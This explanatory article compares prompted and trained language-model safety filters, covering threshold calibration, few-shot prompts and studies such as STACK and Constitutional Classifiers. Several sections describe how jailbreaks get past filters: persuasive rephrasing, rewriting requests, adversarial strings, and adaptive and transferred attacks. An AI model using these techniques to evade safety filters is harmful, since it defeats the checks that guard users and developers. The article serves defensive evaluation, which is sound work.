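# Prompted language models as safety filters: zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and whether attacks carry over from a weaker filter

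## How a language model is prompted to act as a safety filter

A safety filter is a model that reads a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, and decides whether to block it. AI companies use filters alongside their chat models because some users find wordings (jailbreaks) that get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. A filter gives the company another chance to stop the answer before the user sees it.

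Developers build filters out of language models in two ways. They can fine-tune a model's weights on texts labelled harmful or harmless, which produces a *trained filter* such as Google's ShieldGemma or Meta's Llama Guard. They can also make a *prompted filter* by writing a prompt that asks a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful, without changing its weights. Developers can then change the filter's policy by editing the prompt instead of retraining the model.

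Prompting a language model to act as a safety filter predates today's chatbots. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) put a text in quotation marks and added a question, such as whether the text contained a threat. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They tested two early model families, GPT-2 and T5, on 20,000 texts for each of six attributes. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance, the largest reached 72.7% accuracy, and the largest T5 model reached 87.3%. The labels came from Perspective API, an imperfect automatic toxicity scorer, so these figures measure agreement with another classifier.

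Two years later, *LLM Self Defense* (2023) applied the short yes/no prompt to jailbreaks. Phute, Helbling and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two chat models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and asked the same models whether each response was harmful. The prompt contained no examples and barely any instructions. GPT-3.5 judged its own responses with 99% accuracy when the question came after the text. Llama 2 was far more sensitive to the order. It wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless responses, including one about opening a spreadsheet, when the question came first, but only 9% when the question came last. Its detection rate for harmful responses was similar in both cases (96% and 98%). The samples are small, but the gap is wide, and it shows that a prompt can change a filter's false alarm rate while barely affecting its detection rate.

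### From a text to a decision

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the model recommends white vinegar and a thorough rinse. A prompted *output filter* reads the model's response before it reaches the user.

The filter starts from a template, a fixed prompt with an empty slot. Software copies the response about vinegar into the slot, so that the prompt now contains the instructions, the response and a question to answer with "yes" or "no". (Because the judged text shares a prompt with the instructions, an attacker can try to slip instructions of their own into it, which researchers call prompt injection.) The language model processes the whole prompt and assigns a number, called a logit, to every token it could produce next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The filter needs only two of these numbers: z_yes for the token "yes" and z_no for the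 token "no". It turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the gap z_yes − z_no, since dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(z_yes) gives s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))). A gap of zero gives a score of 0.5, and each increase of 1 in the gap multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. If the kettle answer produces z_yes = 11 and z_no = 17, the gap is −6 and the score is about 0.0025.

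Finally, the filter compares the score with a *threshold* and blocks the text if the score is at or above it. The formula gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.5, above which "yes" is more likely than "no", and working thresholds can be far from it. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on output filters, does use 0.5, with the prompt from *LLM Self Defense*.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a system from the general model Gemma 2, with one prompted filter for requests and another for responses. The threshold for requests was 0.0474, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.0474 / 0.9526), or about −3. The filter therefore blocks a request even when "no" is 20 times as likely as "yes". The threshold for responses was 0.0110, a gap of about −4.5, so the filter blocks a response even when "no" is about 90 times as likely. The kettle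 answer, at 0.0025, would pass. In an example from *STACK*, an openly harmful question scored 1.0000 at the first filter, and the chat model's refusal scored 0.0007 at the second.

Trained filters often use the same arithmetic. The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, published a version with two extra settings:

s = (exp(LL_yes / T) + α) / (exp(LL_yes / T) + exp(LL_no / T) + 2α)

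LL is the log-likelihood of each answer. A temperature T above 1 or a positive α pulls scores towards 0.5. The team reported results with T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the expression to the simple formula. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" instead of "yes" or "no", and Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) also took its score from the probability of the first token.

### When the two token scores are missing or extreme

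Some developers cannot access the logits. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of models as content moderators, leaves the token-score columns blank for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini because the company's interface does not provide those scores. Without logits, a developer can still use the generated "yes" or "no" as the verdict, as Phute and colleagues did, but has no threshold to adjust.

The model can also state a probability in words, but this gives a much coarser scale. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had two general models rate nearly 40,000 emails for phishing and spam. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, while a small classifier trained for the task produced 1,176. With so few values, a threshold can go in very few places, and moving it one step can release or block a large group of texts at once.

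Letting the model reason before it answers causes a different problem. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a trained safety filter with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its overall accuracy, but when they allowed it to block only 1% of harmless texts, it caught 13.8% of harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, even when they were wrong. In one example from an untrained model, the score of a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a reasoning filter with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. The templates in *STACK* avoid this problem by asking for the answer before the explanation, so the score is taken before the model writes any reasoning.

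### Requests, responses and whole exchanges

An *input filter* reads the user's request before or while the chat model works on it, an *output filter* reads only the response, and a *transcript filter* reads both together. A question can be harmful to answer even if it contains nothing harmful. Inan and colleagues argue that requests and responses need separate instructions, since users mostly seek information and chat models mostly supply it.

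Many systems combine an input filter with an output filter. The system returns the chat model's response m(q) to a request q only if the input filter's score f_in(q) is below its threshold t_in and the output filter's score f_out(m(q)) is below its threshold t_out. Otherwise the user gets a refusal or an empty reply. A successful attack has to get past the input filter, get the chat model to answer, and get that answer past the output filter. Harmless exchanges also have to pass both filters. If each filter alone blocks 8% of them, the pair blocks between 8% and 16%, depending on how often they block the same ones.

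An output filter can read the response alone or together with the user's request. McKenzie and colleagues withheld the request because text that fools the input filter might also fool a filter that reads the whole transcript. But some responses look innocent unless the filter knows what the user asked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at Anthropic, using trained filters and paid human attackers. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against a system with separate input and output filters, and 2 in 226,000 against a single filter that followed the whole exchange. The single filter's rate was less than half as high, but it used about 50% more compute. The result favours letting the filter see the request, though 2 weaknesses is a small count and the two systems guarded different chat models.

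### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

A *zero-shot prompt* contains instructions and no labelled examples. For a filter that looks after a cookery website, it might be:

> Does the text below give kitchen advice that could injure someone? Reply with yes or no. Text: [SLOT]

A *few-shot prompt* adds examples with the right answers:

> Does the text below give kitchen advice that could injure someone? Reply with yes or no. "Leave the pan handle sticking out over the edge of the hob" is a yes. "Turn the pan handle in towards the wall" is a no. Text: [SLOT]

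The model's weights stay the same in both cases. The examples affect its answer only because they are part of the text it processes, an effect that researchers call in-context learning. The two pan handles are deliberately alike, since a harmless example that resembles a harmful one shows where the policy draws its line. When Inan and colleagues adapted Llama Guard to new policies, they used two to four examples per category and chose safe ones that were hard to tell from unsafe ones. (As this shows, a trained filter can take a few-shot prompt as well.)

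In *STACK*, the few-shot prompts contain one harmful and one harmless example on the same subject, each with a short explanation of its label. They also have longer instructions than the zero-shot prompts, including an order to disregard any purpose the user claims, so a difference in results between the two kinds of prompt may not be due to the examples.

### Why filters need the same false-positive rate

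The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that a filter blocks. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, as the study defines success. Lowering the filter's threshold raises the false-positive rate and reduces the attack success rate, but it does not make the filter better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. For example, a filter with a threshold of zero blocks every text, so no attack succeeds.

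Take two invented filters. A is good and B is poor, but B comes with a low threshold.

| Filter and setting | Harmless texts blocked | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A, original threshold | 1% | 20% |
| B, original threshold | 30% | 5% |
| A, threshold lowered | 30% | 1% |
| B, threshold raised | 1% | 60% |

Anyone who looked only at attacks on the original settings would pick B. At equal false-positive rates, A wins at either level.

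Hu gave several general models the same prompt and the same texts, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B missed similar shares of the harmful texts, 7.7% and 7.5%, but Llama flagged 85% of the harmless texts and Gemma flagged 27%. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless texts but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

To compare filters fairly, researchers *calibrate* each one by running it on harmless texts and choosing the threshold at which it blocks a fixed share of them. McKenzie and colleagues used 4,000 harmless requests and the chat model's responses to them, and required that the input and output filters together block less than 15%. Many pairs of thresholds satisfy this limit, so they chose the pair for which the two filters blocked the most nearly equal shares. The resulting thresholds were 0.0474 and 0.0110.

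A limit of 15% is very loose. McKenzie and colleagues say it would be impractical for most products and favours the defender. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated to 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system blocked 0.05% of Anthropic's actual traffic. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the harmless requests in *STACK* include many that chat models often refuse by mistake, and a filter will block more of those than of ordinary conversation. Still, a company that deployed the *STACK* filters would almost certainly have to raise both thresholds. The same attacks would then succeed at least as often as in the experiment, and probably more often.

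Calibration can also go wrong through plain sampling error. Bista and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, and a threshold tuned on one set of emails gave Claude Sonnet 4 a rate of 4.0% on another. They then used conformal calibration, a method that comes with a guarantee. It takes n harmless texts that played no part in building the filter, counts how many of them score at least as high as the new text, and computes

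p = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

The filter blocks the text when p is no greater than the target rate. With 2,000 harmless texts and a target of 1%, it blocks when at most 19 of them score at least as high as the new one. Claude's false-positive rate fell to 0.8%, and its detection rate dropped from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's scores took only 10 values, and at the nearest permissible threshold it had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and caught only 56.4% of the unwanted emails.

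The guarantee holds only if future harmless texts resemble the calibration texts and the scoring procedure stays fixed. A new model or an edited prompt changes the scores, so the developer has to calibrate again. For the same reason, a researcher comparing a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt on one model needs a separate threshold for each prompt.

### What an attacker has to work with

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. With text filters, attackers often produce such inputs by adding an *adversarial string*, which is text tuned to lower the filter's score. A *universal string* works on many texts without further tuning. Mangaokar and colleagues define it more strictly, as a string that gets any text past the filter. In practice, attackers tune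 a string on a sample of harmful texts and then try it on others, so strings vary in how universal they are.

How hard the tuning is depends on the attacker's access to the filter.

| Access | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|
| Weights | The score of any text, and how each change to the text would move it |
| Scores | The score of any text the attacker submits |
| Decisions | Only whether the filter blocked or passed a text |
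| None | Nothing about the filter before using the attack |

The usual labels blur these distinctions, so two attacks with the same label may have relied on very different information. "White-box" generally means full knowledge of the system and "black-box" little or none, but NIST's description of black-box attackers includes both those who see scores and those who see only decisions. In *PRP*, a black-box attacker sees the probabilities of the answer tokens. In *STACK*, a black-box attacker sees only whether the filter blocked, and the attack labelled white-box used the filters' scores but did not use the weights to compute how to change the text.

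When filters are chained, it also matters whether the attacker can tell which filter blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues call access *semi-separable* when the attacker can send requests only to the whole system but learns which part stopped them. Access is *inseparable* if the attacker sees only the final result. It is *separable* if the attacker can run each part alone, which is unlikely with a company's private system but easy with a copy built at home.

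A *proxy filter* is a filter that the attacker controls and tunes an attack on in place of the real one, which is called the *target filter*. An attack *transfers* if it succeeds on a filter it was not tuned on. In the transfer experiment in *STACK*, the proxy filters had zero-shot prompts, the target filters had few-shot prompts, and the attack was tuned without querying the target.

Attack success rates also depend on what a study counts as success. A string that gets past the target filter doesn't help the attacker if the chat model refuses or gives a vague answer. McKenzie and colleagues had another language model grade each response that came through, and counted a success only if the response was not a refusal and got full marks for being both specific and convincing. The attack success rate by that standard will usually be lower than the rate at which strings get past the filters.

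## The case that a well-prompted general model is enough

The argument for prompting is that a general language model can work as a safety filter without further training, because it has already been trained on a lot of text about threats, fraud and weapons. The developer describes which texts to block, and the model applies the description.

### No labels and no retraining

The usual way to train a filter starts with people sorting thousands of texts into harmful and harmless under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the resulting filter is never given the policy. It learns only whatever separates the two groups of texts. If the operator changes the policy, someone has to revise the labels and retrain the filter, whereas the operator of a prompted filter edits a few sentences in the prompt.

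OpenAI gives as examples a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. A small site may not have enough labelled posts to train a filter for such a purpose. OpenAI made this argument for a model it had fine-tuned, but it applies to any filter that takes its policy from the prompt. A language model can now write labelled training texts from a policy, as one did for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but retraining is still slower than editing a prompt.

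Real policies can be long. Bluesky's content policy runs to about 3,000 words and Meta's to more than 26,000. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave general models increasing amounts of Bluesky's policy. With only the 242 words that define the categories, the models flagged far too many posts. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.)

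On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best general model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60, while Bluesky's own moderation system reached 0.22. Llama Guard 4, a trained filter, scored 0.14, while its general-purpose base model scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower than its base model when given the full policy, which is good evidence that training can tie a filter to one set of categories. But the numbers are rough because only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful. Gemini's scores imply that it caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts, or 1.5% of the harmless total.

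A prompted filter can also improve whenever a better general model comes out, since the developer can move the prompt to the new model and recalibrate the threshold. When Hu gave the same prompt to two sizes of Qwen2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model missed 26% of harmful texts and the 32-billion one missed 9%. False alarms rose from 15% to 19% with the larger model, but overall accuracy improved. However, a newer or more expensive model is not always a better filter. In the Bluesky test, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, while two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, each scored 0.52.

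The costs come when the filter runs. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 to run a commercial model over their 4,000 posts, depending on the model and how much of the policy was in the prompt. Gemini with the full policy cost $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, filtering all 1.14 billion Bluesky posts they had collected from ten months of 2025 would have cost about $14 million. An open model on the operator's own hardware avoids those fees, and a long policy slows it only moderately. Gemma 4 processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with the category definitions alone. Replacing the written policy with examples of past decisions gave Gemini almost the same F1 (0.59) but made the open models more than six times slower.

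For a chatbot company, the computing power a filter uses matters mainly relative to what the chat model uses. OpenAI says that in some recent launches it used as much as 16% of its total computing power on models that reason about safety policies. A company that considers the risk serious enough can use that much, but it is a lot for a filter that runs on every message.

### Six filters against three attacks

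The Bluesky test used ordinary posts, most of them not written to get past a filter. The best evidence that prompting also works against attackers comes from *STACK*, which McKenzie and colleagues released in June 2025 and published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. They compared six filters of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Four were trained as filters (ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4), and two were general models with few-shot prompts (Gemma 2 and Qwen3). Each filter guarded the same chat model, Qwen3-14B, and checked both requests and responses. They set the thresholds so that every system blocked 15% of harmless requests.

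The harmful requests came from two datasets. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests on subjects from illegal goods to disinformation, many of which could also have an innocent purpose. ClearHarm contains unambiguously harmful requests about weapons. McKenzie and colleagues used three existing attacks: persuasive rephrasing (40 attempts per request), rewriting the request as part of another task (200), and random changes to the spelling and capitals (1,000). A request counted as a success if any attempt worked. They did not tune the attacks on the filters, and an attacker would need only the ability to send requests.

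The table gives the attack success rates for persuasive rephrasing and rewriting.

| Filter | Rephrasing, StrongREJECT | Rephrasing, ClearHarm | Rewriting, StrongREJECT | Rewriting, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65% | 99% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemma 2, few-shot prompt | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, few-shot prompt | 33% | 1% | 20% | 9% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% | 4% | 100% |
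| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% | 1% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% | 0% | 28% |

Random changes succeeded at most 4% of the time against any of the filters.

Prompted Gemma 2 had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in every test. The comparison with ShieldGemma is the most informative because Google fine-tuned ShieldGemma from the same base model. On StrongREJECT, persuasive rephrasing succeeded 12% of the time against prompted Gemma 2 and 24% against ShieldGemma. On ClearHarm, it never succeeded against prompted Gemma 2 but succeeded 13% of the time against ShieldGemma. So at least in this experiment, a few-shot prompt made the base model a better filter than Google's fine-tuning did. McKenzie and colleagues think persuasive rephrasing did better on StrongREJECT because many of the requests in that dataset could have an innocent use, which makes it easier to present them, and the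 answers, as harmless.

The results for Qwen3 show that prompting doesn't always beat training. With the same few-shot approach, Qwen3 did worse than ShieldGemma on StrongREJECT under persuasive rephrasing (33% against 24%) and worse on both datasets under rewriting. It was clearly better only against persuasive rephrasing on ClearHarm. The two prompted models have 8 and 9 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain Qwen3's weaker results. Calibration corrects for any reluctance to flag texts, so the results mean that Qwen3 was worse at telling disguised harmful requests from harmless ones. One possible reason is that the Qwen3 filter was guarding a chat model from its own family, and a wording that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other. The experiment can't test this, because every filter guarded the same chat model. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that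 a prompt that works well on one model will work well on another.

The two Llama Guard filters look especially weak on ClearHarm, but the unguarded chat model also complied with attacks more often there. Against persuasive rephrasing, Llama Guard 3 reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 47% on StrongREJECT and from 99% to 77% on ClearHarm, so it stopped roughly a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks on each benchmark.

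### How well the comparison holds up

The filters might rank differently at a false-positive rate most products could accept, such as 1%, than they did at 15%. Two filters can perform equally well at a low threshold and very differently at a high one, depending on how many harmful texts each scores just above the low one. McKenzie and colleagues published the scores for one weapons request after persuasive rephrasing. Gemma 2 gave the rephrased request 0.9998 and the chat model's answer 0.9964, so it would have blocked both even with a threshold of 0.99. This is encouraging for the prompted filter, but it is only one request.

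The few-shot prompts were also well suited to stopping one of the attacks, persuasive rephrasing. That attack often works by giving the request a purpose, and the prompts include an instruction to ignore any purpose the user claims. A supporter of prompting could fairly reply that this is the advantage of a prompt, because a developer who learns of a new kind of attack can add a sentence about it the same day. Gemma 2 also stopped every rewritten request, so its success did not depend entirely on that instruction. Qwen3 had the same instruction but still let through 20% of the rewritten StrongREJECT requests.

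The comparison may have been unfair to the trained filters designed to process a whole exchange, because a blank space replaced the user's request when they judged a response. This may have made them worse as output filters, but it does not explain all of their failures. They received the full request when used as input filters, and WildGuard failed in that role too. With 200 attempts per request, the rewriting attack got every ClearHarm request past WildGuard's input check, the chat model and WildGuard's output check.

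The most serious limitation is that the attacks did not adapt to the filters. McKenzie and colleagues later built an attack tuned on the Gemma 2 system, using only the information that a request had been blocked and at which stage. It succeeded 71% of the time on ClearHarm against the same filters that had stopped persuasive rephrasing completely. A version tuned on other filters reached 33%. The 71% was the best of four finished attacks, and the computing cost about $1,000. The 0% in the table therefore applies to attackers who use a ready-made method without adjusting it. The tuned attack does not show that a trained filter would have done better, since there is no matching result for ShieldGemma.

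### Filters trained to read a policy

A developer can also train a filter to apply written policies in general, and each operator then supplies its own policy in the prompt. The operator uses this trained filter like a prompted one and needs no labelled data.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, takes a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. It is an open version of an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

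DynaGuard (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of rules, which don't have to be about safety in the usual sense. The paper mentions Air Canada, which was held responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. No standard list of harms includes unauthorised refunds. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 conversations with varied policies and 40,000 examples from ordinary safety datasets.

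Mistral's Shieldstral, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, takes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. It answers with a single token and computes its score from "yes" and "no", as a prompted filter does. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 54.1 million examples. Many pair one text with several questions, so the right answer depends on the question. For instance, a text about a kidnapping is harmful but gets a "no" if the question is about physical violence.

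All three developers compared their filters with the models they started from. The rows below come from different tests, so they aren't comparable.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Several OpenAI policies at once, accuracy | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaGuard's test of unseen rules, F1 | 60.7% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-3B | Shieldstral's test of narrowly defined harms, F1 | 0% | 88.7% |

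The gains are large, though Ministral's 0% is partly due to calibration. It flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Gemma 2 worked well in *STACK* with thresholds far below that, and Ministral might also have caught some harmful texts at a lower threshold.

When Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model on ordinary safety data alone, its F1 on unseen rules rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%, but training on varied policies raised it to 75.4%. Two filters with fixed categories, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, scored 13.1% and 20.9% on the same test, far below the untrained Qwen3-8B. On six standard safety benchmarks, however, WildGuard averaged 80.0% and Qwen3-8B averaged 68.8%. Prompting is therefore strongest when the policy is unlike anything the trained filters have learned.

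A larger general model can make up for much of its missing policy training. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a filter counted as correct on a text only if it gave the right label under every policy in the prompt. With only a prompt, the general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, close to the two policy-trained models' 46.3% and 43.6%. OpenAI's internal tool scored highest, at 52.2%.

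### Policy-reading filters in 2026

By late 2026 developers had several such models to choose from. In March OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offered ready-made policies for teenage users, written as prompts. Mistral released Shieldstral with open weights in August, and it runs on a single 16 GB graphics card, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). That month *RePolicy* (2026) described a filter for AI agents that first learns to select the applicable policy from a library.

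The smaller models are now close to the larger ones on simple policies. Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both averaged an F1 of 84.9% on standard text benchmarks. On Mistral's own test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and OpenAI's model scored 94.1%, but OpenAI's model takes much longer to answer because it writes out its reasoning.

The best general models are ahead on complicated policies, however. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty, and asked for the exact set of rules that the conversation broke. In the easiest policies, each rule stood alone. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules in invented terms that no model could have seen in training. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, found the exact set in 54.0%, 35.3% and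 12.9% of cases, from easiest to hardest. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

These figures understate how useful the models would be as filters. The average conversation broke about six rules, and a filter needs to detect only one of them to block the conversation. Much of the trained model's difficulty came from handling the whole policy at once. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. But this requires running the filter once per rule, and the policies averaged almost 29 rules. DynaGuard did poorly even with one rule at a time, finding the exact set in about 2% of cases, so its good results on its own test did not carry over to these policies.

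None of these tests measures how well policy-reading filters resist an attacker who tunes text on them. OpenAI did test whether a user's message could make the models disobey an instruction in the system prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the models they came from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the figures may not apply to their use as filters, but they give no reason to think that policy training makes a model harder to manipulate.

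The extreme scores typical of reasoning filters also affect gpt-oss-safeguard. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, a 1% false-positive rate required a cut-off score within a hundred-millionth of 1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Some verdicts changed from one run to the next, so the researchers had to use the majority verdict from three runs. Shieldstral avoids the reasoning step, but it needed training on tens of millions of examples to perform so well without it. OpenAI accepts that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers consider training one for more complex risks.

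## The case for training a filter on the task

The main argument for training a filter is that it can learn from millions of labelled examples, while a prompt has room for a few dozen, or perhaps a few hundred. Examples in a prompt also take up space every time the filter reads a text, which training avoids. With this much training on one task, a small model may do it better than a large general model while using far less compute. A trained filter can also learn to judge a half-written response, so the system can cut off a harmful answer before the user has read it all.

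These advantages matter most to a large AI company. If such a company wants to stop its chat model from helping with chemical weapons, it has a narrow policy to enforce, millions of conversations to check and attackers who keep trying. It can spread the cost of training a filter over all those conversations.

### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic published the main direct comparison of prompted and trained filters in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input filter and an output filter to block information about chemical weapons. They first wrote a *constitution*, a plain-language list of topics to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and topics to allow, such as high-school chemistry.

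A language model then wrote requests on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless responses. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training because an ordinary chat model would have refused to write many of the examples. They prompted a second model to remove any refusals that still appeared. They made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and then added ordinary harmless texts.

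Training on examples generated from the list of allowed topics improved the filters' robustness by more than 40%. A filter that flags ordinary chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within its false-positive limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. The list also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because Anthropic wanted these filters to catch only one kind of harm.

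### A small trained model against a large prompted one

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared them with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. One had a zero-shot prompt, one reasoned step by step before its verdict, and one had a few-shot prompt with 32 examples from the training data. The chat model that the filters protected was an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

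The attacks disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with combinations of known jailbreaks, ciphers, translations and rewordings. The researchers held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Some attacks came from staff who had tested earlier prototypes, but the set was fixed, so no one adapted an attack to the filters under test. An attack counted as a success only if the answer addressed the original question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer.

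Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals in longer WildChat conversations, block at most 5% of single WildChat requests, and add at most 5 points to refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that chat models tend to refuse. They chose the thresholds on the same jailbreaks they used for the test, which makes the result look better than it should, but probably only slightly, because they had only two numbers to adjust.

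The trained filters reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and that the increase was not statistically significant. The filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chat model.

The trained pair stopped more jailbreaks than any of the three prompted versions while refusing fewer ordinary conversations, so a poor choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the difference. It also cost less.

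The difference in cost comes almost entirely from the size of the models. Sharma and colleagues estimated costs from Anthropic's prices and a sample of real traffic. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of a filter's cost comes from reading the input. Haiku's price per input token was just over a quarter of Sonnet's, so the trained pair cost about a quarter as much as the chat model. At the list prices of the time, the same calculation gives an added cost of about 89% for Sonnet with a zero-shot prompt and about 100% with step-by-step reasoning. The 32 examples add nothing to the estimate because it assumes the system processes the fixed part of the prompt once and reuses the result. A prompted Haiku would have cost about as much as the trained one, but the comparison didn't include one.

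Trained filters may have outperformed prompted ones partly because training can override a chat model's existing tendencies. Sharma and colleagues got better filters when they started from a version of Haiku that had not been trained as a chat assistant. They suggest that safety training gives a model broad ideas of harm, such as that any discussion of explosives is dangerous, and that these conflict with a narrower policy. A prompted chat model has the same tendencies, and only the prompt can correct them.

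But Sonnet's prompts left out the constitution's detailed lists of what to block and allow, while the trained filters had learned from examples of every topic on those lists. The prompts described chemical weapons in general terms, with instructions to flag ciphers and avoid excessive suspicion. Detailed rules had helped the general models in the Bluesky test, so including the constitution in the prompt might have narrowed the gap. Adding more examples to the prompt did help, but Sonnet still did worse than the trained Haiku.

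The average refusal rate also does not show which questions trigger false alarms. The trained filters blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions beyond those the chat model refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of very difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a science benchmark. Larger trained filters made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that Haiku's limited ability in chemistry was the cause. A developer who saves money with a small filter may therefore get more false alarms in specialist subjects.

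Anthropic also paid people to attack its trained filters. In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found one jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use. In a public test of a later version in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, and one entry contained a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Neither test included a prompted filter, so the results don't show whether one would have failed sooner, or by how much.

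### Checking a response while the model writes it

In a prompted filter, the question normally comes after the text, so checking a response after every new token would mean processing the question again each time. Sharma and colleagues instead added a small layer to the output filter that produces a score z_t at each token t. The filter processes the response once, as it is generated, and the system stops the response if the score passes the threshold.

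During training, the filter learns to predict from the first t tokens whether the whole response will be harmful. If p_t is the predicted probability and y is the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

L = λ · L_text − Σ_t [y ln(p_t) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p_t)]

The sum penalises wrong predictions at every token. L_text is the usual next-word prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. At the start of training, p_t depends only on the score at token t. The researchers gradually replaced it with the highest prediction so far, because a system can't take back a decision to stop a response.

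Harmful and harmless responses often begin the same way, which makes training difficult. The label describes the whole response, so training pushes the filter towards predicting 0.5 for an innocent opening. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in Anthropic's 2026 system by averaging the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would be less likely to trigger a block, and by weighting the loss at each token in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is now the averaged score.

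If the score is −4 during an innocent opening and +3 once the harmful instructions begin, a token in the instructions counts about 1,100 times (exp(7)) as much as one in the opening. The filter can therefore treat the opening as harmless with almost no increase in its training loss. In a harmless response, the same weighting heavily penalises any passage that the filter confidently flags.

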